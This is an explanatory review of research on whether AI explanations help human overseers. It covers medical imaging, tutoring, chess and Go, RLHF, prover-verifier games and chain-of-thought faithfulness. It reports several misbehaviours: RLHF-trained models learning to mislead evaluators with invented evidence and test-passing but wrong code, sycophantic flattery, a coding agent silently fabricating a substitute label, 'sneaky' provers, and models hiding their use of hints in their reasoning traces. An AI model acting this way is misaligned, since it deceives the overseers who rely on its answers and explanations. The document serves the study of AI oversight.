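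The experiment would have to be large. Suppose highlighted paths lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points more on large clear mazes than on small smudged ones. If acceptance were near 50%, the researchers would need nearly 800 judgments of wrong answers for each combination of maze type and explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That is about ten times as many as each group made in Cohen and colleagues' study.

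## Whether expertise widens the range in which explanations help

A chest X-ray that puzzles an emergency doctor may be routine for a radiologist. Researchers can therefore vary difficulty by giving the same items to people with different levels of skill, which is a cleaner test than Wang and Yin's comparison of a familiar task with an unfamiliar one. If experts benefit from explanations where novices don't, training overseers would let them oversee harder tasks.

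Expertise has two opposing effects on the range in which explanations help. Experts can solve more tasks unaided, so they need fewer explanations, but they can also check explanations that a novice cannot. A simple model shows how these effects combine. As before, an overseer will spend at most five minutes on an answer, and a novice can check an explanation in a tenth of the time it takes to solve the task.

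| Overseer | Tasks on which the explanation helps (by the time a novice would need to solve them) |
|---|---|
| Novice | 5 to 50 minutes |
| Expert who solves and checks four times as fast | 20 to 200 minutes |
| Expert who solves four times as fast but checks no faster | 20 to 50 minutes |
| Expert who solves four times as fast and checks 20 times as fast | 20 to 1,000 minutes |

If expertise speeds up solving and checking equally, the range moves towards harder tasks, but its longest task is still ten times as long as its shortest. By that measure, the range widens only if expertise speeds up checking more than solving. It shrinks if a novice can check the explanation as quickly as an expert, as with a path through a maze, because the expert no longer needs help with the easier tasks.

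The model also implies that neither novices nor experts should benefit more from explanations in general. On a task that would take a novice 10 minutes, only the novice needs help. On a task that would take the novice 100 minutes, the novice can't use the explanation, but an expert who checks four times as fast can. An experiment at a single level of difficulty could therefore show a larger benefit for either group.

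### Arrows on chest X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists to diagnose eight patients. Every case came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. In half the cases, arrows also marked the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist, though a radiologist had written all of it.

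The arrows raised non-specialists' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (*p* = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.41 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.120). The paper doesn't test whether the two gains differ. Judging by the *p*-values, the gap of 2.25 points has a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could easily have produced it, and it is only weak evidence that explanations help people with less expertise more. The analysis also covers only six of the eight patients, because one had a normal X-ray and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

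The radiologists had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the non-specialists. On the one case that most doctors found hard, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too. That fits the model, in which experts need help only when a task is hard enough for them, but one patient is weak evidence.

A more serious limit is that the advice was always correct, and a diagnosis counted as accurate whenever the doctor agreed with it. A doctor who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measured how much the arrows raised acceptance of correct advice, but could not show their effect on acceptance of wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues think their participants would have missed errors, because doctors in an earlier study with the same X-rays often failed to reject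 bad advice.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which some of the AI's predictions were wrong. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, at about ten seconds per image. Everyone saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same kinds of help.

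The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items people caught and the share of sound items they passed. People cannot score well on it by passing everything.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
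| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Laypeople recruited online also did the factory task. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so it is not good evidence that the workers gained more. Both groups also caught about 11 percentage points more of the defects with heatmaps. Familiarity with the boards seems to have mattered little, perhaps because laypeople can often see that a component is missing once a heatmap shows them where to look.

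The workers and the radiologists both averaged more than 13 years in their jobs, yet heatmaps led the workers to overrule more wrong predictions and the radiologists to overrule fewer. The effort of checking may explain the difference, since a worker can confirm a marked defect at a glance, but even an experienced radiologist still has to interpret a marked shadow.

The AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so a few unusual images could have decided both results for wrong predictions. Senoner and colleagues report a significance test for the workers' improvement but none for the radiologists' decline.

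Heatmaps still helped the radiologists on balance. They raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 45 of 50 X-rays, so the net gain in ordinary accuracy was about 8 points (0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9). The radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they saw heatmaps, so the gain came mainly from fewer false alarms. If the AI had been right less than about 42% of the time, the same effects would have made the radiologists less accurate overall.

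Other results for specialists are weaker. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, but its participants also saw a systematically biased AI, which may have reduced their trust in the sound one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

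### Counts from medicine as a whole

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. It tallied the effect of expertise on the benefit of AI help separately from the effect of explanations on performance.

| Question | Result | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains more from AI help? | Experts and non-experts about equally | 9 |
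| | Non-experts | 6 |
| | Experts | 2 |
| Do explanations improve performance with AI? | Yes | 5 |
| | No effect | 6 |
| | They make it worse | 2 |

The counts on expertise cover AI help in general, and most of that help may come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. They lean towards non-experts, but if neither group had an advantage, eight studies would still split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time. The counts also give small studies the same weight as large ones.

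One study found that explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, as we would expect if only experts can check explanations on hard cases. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. Three studies, including the first, found that explanations could make wrong advice more harmful.

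*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of laypeople reading radiology reports, is more encouraging about novices. On some tasks, participants' own judgments and the AI's predictions were both wrong, but participants moved to the right answer when they saw the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction. An explanation can therefore sometimes help people reject the answer it was meant to support, even if they could not have found the right one alone.

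Experiments with language models have not shown a consistent advantage for either group. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes experiments on work more generally in which less skilled people gained most from AI help, though performance sometimes fell when a task was beyond the AI's abilities. None of these results isolates the effect of explanations.

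### Tutors who overrule good advice

An education experiment did separate the effect of explanations from the effect of answers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Under the guidelines, effective praise recognises a particular effort, so "good job" is not enough. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, labelled each example as effective or not and was right 80% of the time. Participants saw its label alone, with a rationale, with highlights, or with both.

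| Shown | Right labels accepted by tutors | Right labels accepted by novices | Wrong labels accepted by tutors | Wrong labels accepted by novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 79.4% | 86.6% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and rationale | 84.4% | 88.5% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label and highlights | 79.8% | 90.1% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| All three | 84.0% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that novices relied on the AI too much and that experts rejected too much good advice. The table supports both statements, but the two groups were about equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. The averages give a *d′*, a measure of this ability, of 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for novices with the label alone, and between 0.34 and 0.47 for both groups in every condition. The tutors demanded more evidence before agreeing. Novices were more accurate because they agreed more readily and the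 AI was right four times out of five.

Rationales made people accept more right labels and more wrong ones, while highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither type of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and both made people take longer. Among tutors, rationales raised acceptance of right labels by 5 points and of wrong labels by 9, so professional training did not protect them from persuasion.

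However, the tutors were probably not experts at this task. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, and the novices judged 71.4% correctly. All participants had just taken a short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors started with. The experiment is better evidence about professional confidence than about skill.

### An error that an agent left in its work

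Overseers increasingly have to judge whole pieces of work, which is harder than agreeing or disagreeing with a label. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company think aloud while building a model to predict which employees will leave. The participants had 30 minutes and the help of a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on the skills they reported, eight were experts in data science and 12 were novices.

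The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions. When working alone, the agent made up a substitute label. For example, it might count people with long hours and few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would appear more than 90% accurate because it had learned the agent's own rule, and nobody could learn from it who actually leaves.

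Six experts and nine novices produced a trained model. Four of the experts' models and seven of the novices' had this flaw, and none of those 11 people noticed it. Only two people spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists from the expert group. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be chance, but only experts recognised the problem, which suggests that expertise was necessary but not sufficient for recognising it.

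How people worked seems to explain some of this. When questioned about what they had built, the experts scored 51% on average and the novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it, and said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." Novices tended to finish more of the task. Two of them had the AI check its own work and completed everything, but neither found the flaw in their model. Another read the agent's output patiently but said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues."

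Participants also reviewed a different analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who did not use a certain tool. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation was only −0.005, which is practically zero. They caught errors visible in the text more often than errors they could find only by comparing the text with the results.

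Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They did not vary the explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations helped. It does show that overseers with enough expertise to recognise an error can still skip the checking that would reveal it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

When a machine beats every human at a task, no human expert can serve as a standard. Chess has been such a task for decades. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

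AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*, as it evaluates the board. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. They then looked for a vector *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ from a worse one. The vector gives each position a score, and positions in the better continuation must score at least as high. Among the vectors that met this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. Each such vector was a candidate concept, a possible reason for preferring one plan to another. To find advanced ideas, they used positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

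Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
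- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than two in 100 candidate concepts survived the filtering. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a human may still have thought of it before.

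Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first chose a move in every puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts, so the only explanations were examples of good play.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
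|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the four went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If they calculated the error across the 13 concepts, it must be at least 0.32, given two declines and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The improvement would still be statistically significant at that minimum, but by a much smaller margin than with the published figure.

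One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a wasted move. Several moves later, White could sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

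### What four players without a control group can show

The four grandmasters in the study chose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing examples of its play, but the study can't show that this was because they had learned the particular concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but with only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, a player's second set could easily have been less difficult. Players may also have got used to this kind of puzzle, or realised that the natural move was usually wrong and started to look for strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway.

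A control group of other grandmasters could separate these explanations. They would study AlphaZero continuations that illustrated different concepts, then take the same final test. If they improved as much, the original group would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. The researchers made this kind of comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and examples of the right concept worked better than random ones. Doing the same with grandmasters would be harder, because very few players are this strong and each puzzle took them a long time.

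An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how learning could fail. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more. One player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because a rook move seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero had calculated the same reply but evaluated the rook as badly placed there.

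### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its successors were soon much stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 5,185 and that no human has exceeded 3,900. If the two ratings are comparable, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

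People nevertheless learned from these programs. Scientific American, describing a study by Shin and colleagues (2023), reports that the quality of human moves had stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise after 2016–2017. The study also found that players made more previously unrecorded moves, and that these moves became associated with better decisions. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves by professionals and found that the improvement was largest early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest. Bilalić and colleagues report that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points within two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

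The timing of professional Go players' improvement suggests that seeing AlphaGo's moves was not enough. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by professionals and found that they improved only after they could observe an AI's reasoning as well as its actions. Shin, Kim and Kim presented this research at a cognitive science conference in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The essayist Karlsson notes that the improvement came 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when Leela Zero, an open-source program, was released.

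This is the best evidence in any of these studies that explanations help people learn from a system that outperforms them. But players who can run the program themselves can do more than view its reasoning. They can also ask about positions from their own games, try alternatives and get immediate feedback. We can't use the timing to separate these benefits from the value of the explanation. The sources also differ slightly on the timing, since Bilalić and colleagues date the release of a free program to early 2017.

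A natural experiment makes it more likely that access to the new programs caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of Korean players who had no access while in the army. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life may also have left less time for practice, but the comparison is evidence that not every player was improving anyway.

The best chess players have not shown the same effect. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that their moves had improved steadily for four decades, and that the arrival of neural-network programs in the late 2010s made no significant difference. But Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Chess players had already trained with superhuman programs for years, so they may have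 had less to learn than Go players did.

### Learning from a system and catching its errors

The Go studies give good evidence that experts can learn from a superhuman system, and the grandmaster study adds a small demonstration. None of these studies tests whether experts can catch the system's errors. The grandmaster study counted AlphaZero's move as the solution, so a grandmaster who found a better move would have been marked wrong. In the formula for an explanation's worth, the machine's accuracy was therefore 100% by definition, as it was for the advice in the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, and only acceptance of right answers could change.

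The Go studies have a similar limit, because they judge human moves against a program's. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how closely human moves have come to match AI moves since 2017 and suggests that players may be copying the AI's solutions. If players copied a program's mistaken preference, the measure would show an improvement. Such mistakes are possible even in very strong programs. The 2023 version of the grandmaster study cites evidence that small, deliberate changes to a position may mislead AlphaZero.

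Learning from a system could still make people better at overseeing it. Someone who understands why AlphaZero provokes a pawn advance might notice when it does so for no reason. But people who learn from a system may adopt its mistakes, just as auditors might repeat a team's errors if they prepare with the same AI the team used.

Even a good learner would struggle to tell a mistake from an idea they had not yet understood. Suppose AlphaZero were wrong on 2% of positions like those in the study, and that the grandmasters always disagreed with it when it was wrong. When it was right, they chose a different move 75% of the time before the lesson and 53% after it. AlphaZero would then be wrong in about 2.6% of their disagreements before the lesson and 3.7% after it, so the grandmasters could learn a lot about chess and still be mistaken in more than 96% of their objections. They might do better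 if they could study AlphaZero's continuation before deciding, but nobody asked them to accept or reject its move on that basis.

Chess would allow a direct test. Researchers could show grandmasters AlphaZero's recommendations, including some that a stronger program or a much longer search had found to be mistakes. The players would accept or reject each move, seeing it either alone or with its continuation, both before and after lessons on AlphaZero's concepts. A control group would study other games instead. If the lessons improved oversight, players would accept more good moves without accepting more bad ones.

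## Whether training makes explanations easier or harder to check

Lessons may make overseers better at checking explanations, but developers also keep training the models that write them. Much of that training rewards answers people approve of, which may teach a model to sound convincing even when it is wrong. Developers can also reward explanations that a weaker judge can check. Whether today's findings hold for later models depends on which kind of training has the larger effect.

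### Training on approval

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, the model can get higher predicted ratings by producing more of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, and could consult the text. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes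 to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both models were small and far weaker than current ones.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with a reward based either on people's ratings of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because the students also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

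| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

With the first reward, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programming, though the models hardly improved at either task. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of such training, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with general preferences.

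Persuasion alone would have produced better results than these, because people would also have accepted more right answers. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so if the share of right programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. Evaluators got worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, even though they spent at least as much time and wrote slightly more tests.

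Training seems to have removed the mistakes that people look for. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. In the experiment by Park and colleagues on flawed moral reasoning, contradictions were the flaw people noticed most often, so overseers lose one of their best clues when a model avoids them. Programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

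The reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, correctness improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. But the model's arguments on reading questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". Rewarding only correct answers therefore avoids teaching a model to mislead, but it doesn't teach the model to explain its answers.

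Later evidence points the same way, though it measures something slightly different. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became so agreeable after an April 2025 update that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biases in people's preferences can lead to such behaviour. Flattery and vague wording probably make oversight harder, but these results don't show how many more wrong answers overseers accept.

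### Saying what people would believe

More careful evaluators would reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues found, but nobody would be able to check the answers to some questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model may have information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show, and the problem is how to get the model to report it.

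Developers could train a "reporter" to read a model's internal state and answer questions about it, using cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training: a direct translator, which reports what the internal state represents, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching camera footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers whenever people's beliefs are correct, so the training can't distinguish them. If someone tampers with the cameras so that the footage looks normal, the human simulator reports that all is well.

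Mistakes in the training answers would favour the simulator. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 100 wrong. A truthful reporter matches 9,900 of their answers, while a perfect simulator matches all 10,000. Correcting the mistakes only makes the two tie, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome in that case to a coin flip.

When two reporters do equally well, training might also favor the one that is simpler for the model to learn, and simulating a person could be simpler than translating the model's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to counter this, such as rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the internal state. A simulator could still earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the footage, so its answers would depend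 on the state without conveying what the state represents.

This argument shows only what could happen, and direct translation may be easier to learn. If it isn't, explanations could pass every check people can make and still be worthless on the questions people can't check.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to reward checkability directly. Working at OpenAI, they used a small model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human overseer, and a much larger one, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted the verifier to accept the prover's right solutions and to reject any wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Training went in rounds:

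1. The researchers trained the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it had to write right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong ones that did.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples and began again with fresh copies of both models.

The prover's reward depended on how far a solution's score was above or below the average for that problem.

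| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an above-average score | The amount above average | Minus that amount |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | Minus that amount | The amount above average |
| Any, with a below-average score | −1 | −1 |

Over the rounds, the prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and the flaws in those solutions became subtler. In one late example, the task is to work out how many gallons of paint will cover 1,150 square feet if one gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution has 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 and an answer of four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough.

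To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave 75 participants 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. Each participant saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so persuasion alone could not raise their accuracy. Over the rounds, participants judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were about as easy for people to judge, though not clearly easier.

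OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* reports that when training rewarded only right answers, solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as they did checking less optimised ones. So even a reward that doesn't favour persuasion can make explanations harder to check.

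People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. But this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The method has two limits that matter for superhuman systems. It worked when the verifier was trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. The method also needs problems with known answers for training. On other problems, it relies on the prover's solutions staying clear and honest where nobody has tested them, and the argument about human simulators gives reason to doubt that they would.

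### The cost in accuracy

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Few developers in a competitive market would accept a loss of 20 percentage points.

Kim and Lee propose dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator writes arguments for wrong answers so that the verifier learns to catch them.

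| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly fell. The comparison with the single prover may make the method look better than it is, because that prover could not reason before writing its proof.

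Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but those qualities could also make a wrong solution more convincing. The translator has to justify the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and 43% of this solver's answers were wrong, so the method depends on the verifier or overseer noticing the flaw. Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" because it keeps the solver's answer, but its text does not have to show how the solver found that answer.

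### Reasoning traces on easy and hard questions

A model's answer doesn't always depend on what its reasoning trace contains, even though the model produces the trace on the way to the answer. Traces are therefore not necessarily safer than translated solutions. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this dependence in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They changed one step in a trace that had led to a right answer, deleted the steps after it, and made the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, the original step had not determined the result.

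| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% (solves 86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The first figure in each cell is how often the model gave a wrong answer after the change, and the figure in brackets is how often it normally solves such questions. Gemma and Llama depended more on their traces for questions they found harder. The pattern is weaker in the DeepSeek model, whose reasoning training seems to have taught it to recover from errors. Some of the differences may be exaggerated, since human raters checking a random sample put Gemma's figure at 24% for hard reasoning, 15% for exam questions and zero for school mathematics. All three models are also small.

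Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared them with another model that read only the trace. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before it was evident from the trace. The difference between the two methods' rates of improvement was 0.417, where zero means they improved at the same rate. On graduate-level science questions, it was 0.012. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may still have been for show.

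Two other studies support this, but with less evidence on hard questions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on easy tasks and found that few of the steps written by general-purpose models were necessary for their answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), medical answers depended more on the stated reasoning on harder questions, but only 23 questions were hard.

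The evidence is mixed. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the final step of a trace became less faithful as the model grew less certain of its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but it found no clear link between certainty and the faithfulness of the trace as a whole. A model may therefore rely more on its trace when a question is hard, yet still write a final step that overstates how well the reasoning supports the answer.

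Researchers have also tested faithfulness by planting a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A, and checking whether the model mentions it in its trace. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used less than 20% of the time. A replication on newer models, *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, found that they often used simple hints without saying so but rarely followed complex ones. This fits METR's suggestion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a trace is a scratchpad for demanding work, not a full record of a model's reasoning. The test may be losing its value, though. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted hints much less than earlier models did. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes this remark but, judging by its title, is more optimistic about the test.

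### Whether traces become unreadable

A trace that determines the answer is of little use to an overseer who can't read it. In a 2025 paper, a researcher who writes as Jozdien reported that DeepSeek-R1's traces were often illegible on hard science questions. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with a different company hosting the model. The share of traces that a judge model scored as highly illegible fell from 20.3% to zero, and R1 answered more questions correctly. Jozdien accepted that a faulty setup had contaminated the original results, so they are poor evidence that hard questions make traces unreadable.

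There is better evidence that stronger models write traces that are harder for others to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the tasks. Traces from the highest-performing and the most efficient models helped least. For mathematics and logic, this measure also predicted how well weak models could verify the traces. The readers in this study were all models, and people may find different things hard to follow.

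### Hard for the model or hard for the overseer

These studies define difficulty by how often the model succeeds, while most experiments on oversight use tasks that people find hard. A model can easily solve a problem that its overseer can't.

| | Easy for the overseer | Hard for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for the model** | The answer depends little on the trace, and the overseer doesn't need it | The answer depends little on the trace, but the overseer needs help |
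| **Hard for the model** | The answer depends more on the trace, and the overseer can often spot a mistake in it | The answer depends more on the trace, but the overseer may be unable to follow it |

As models improve, they can do more tasks without a reasoning trace, while people's abilities change much less. Consistent with this, Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to settle on answers earlier. A growing share of the answers that people find hard to check may therefore be ones the model could have given without its trace. Reading the trace would then reveal little about how the model reached them.

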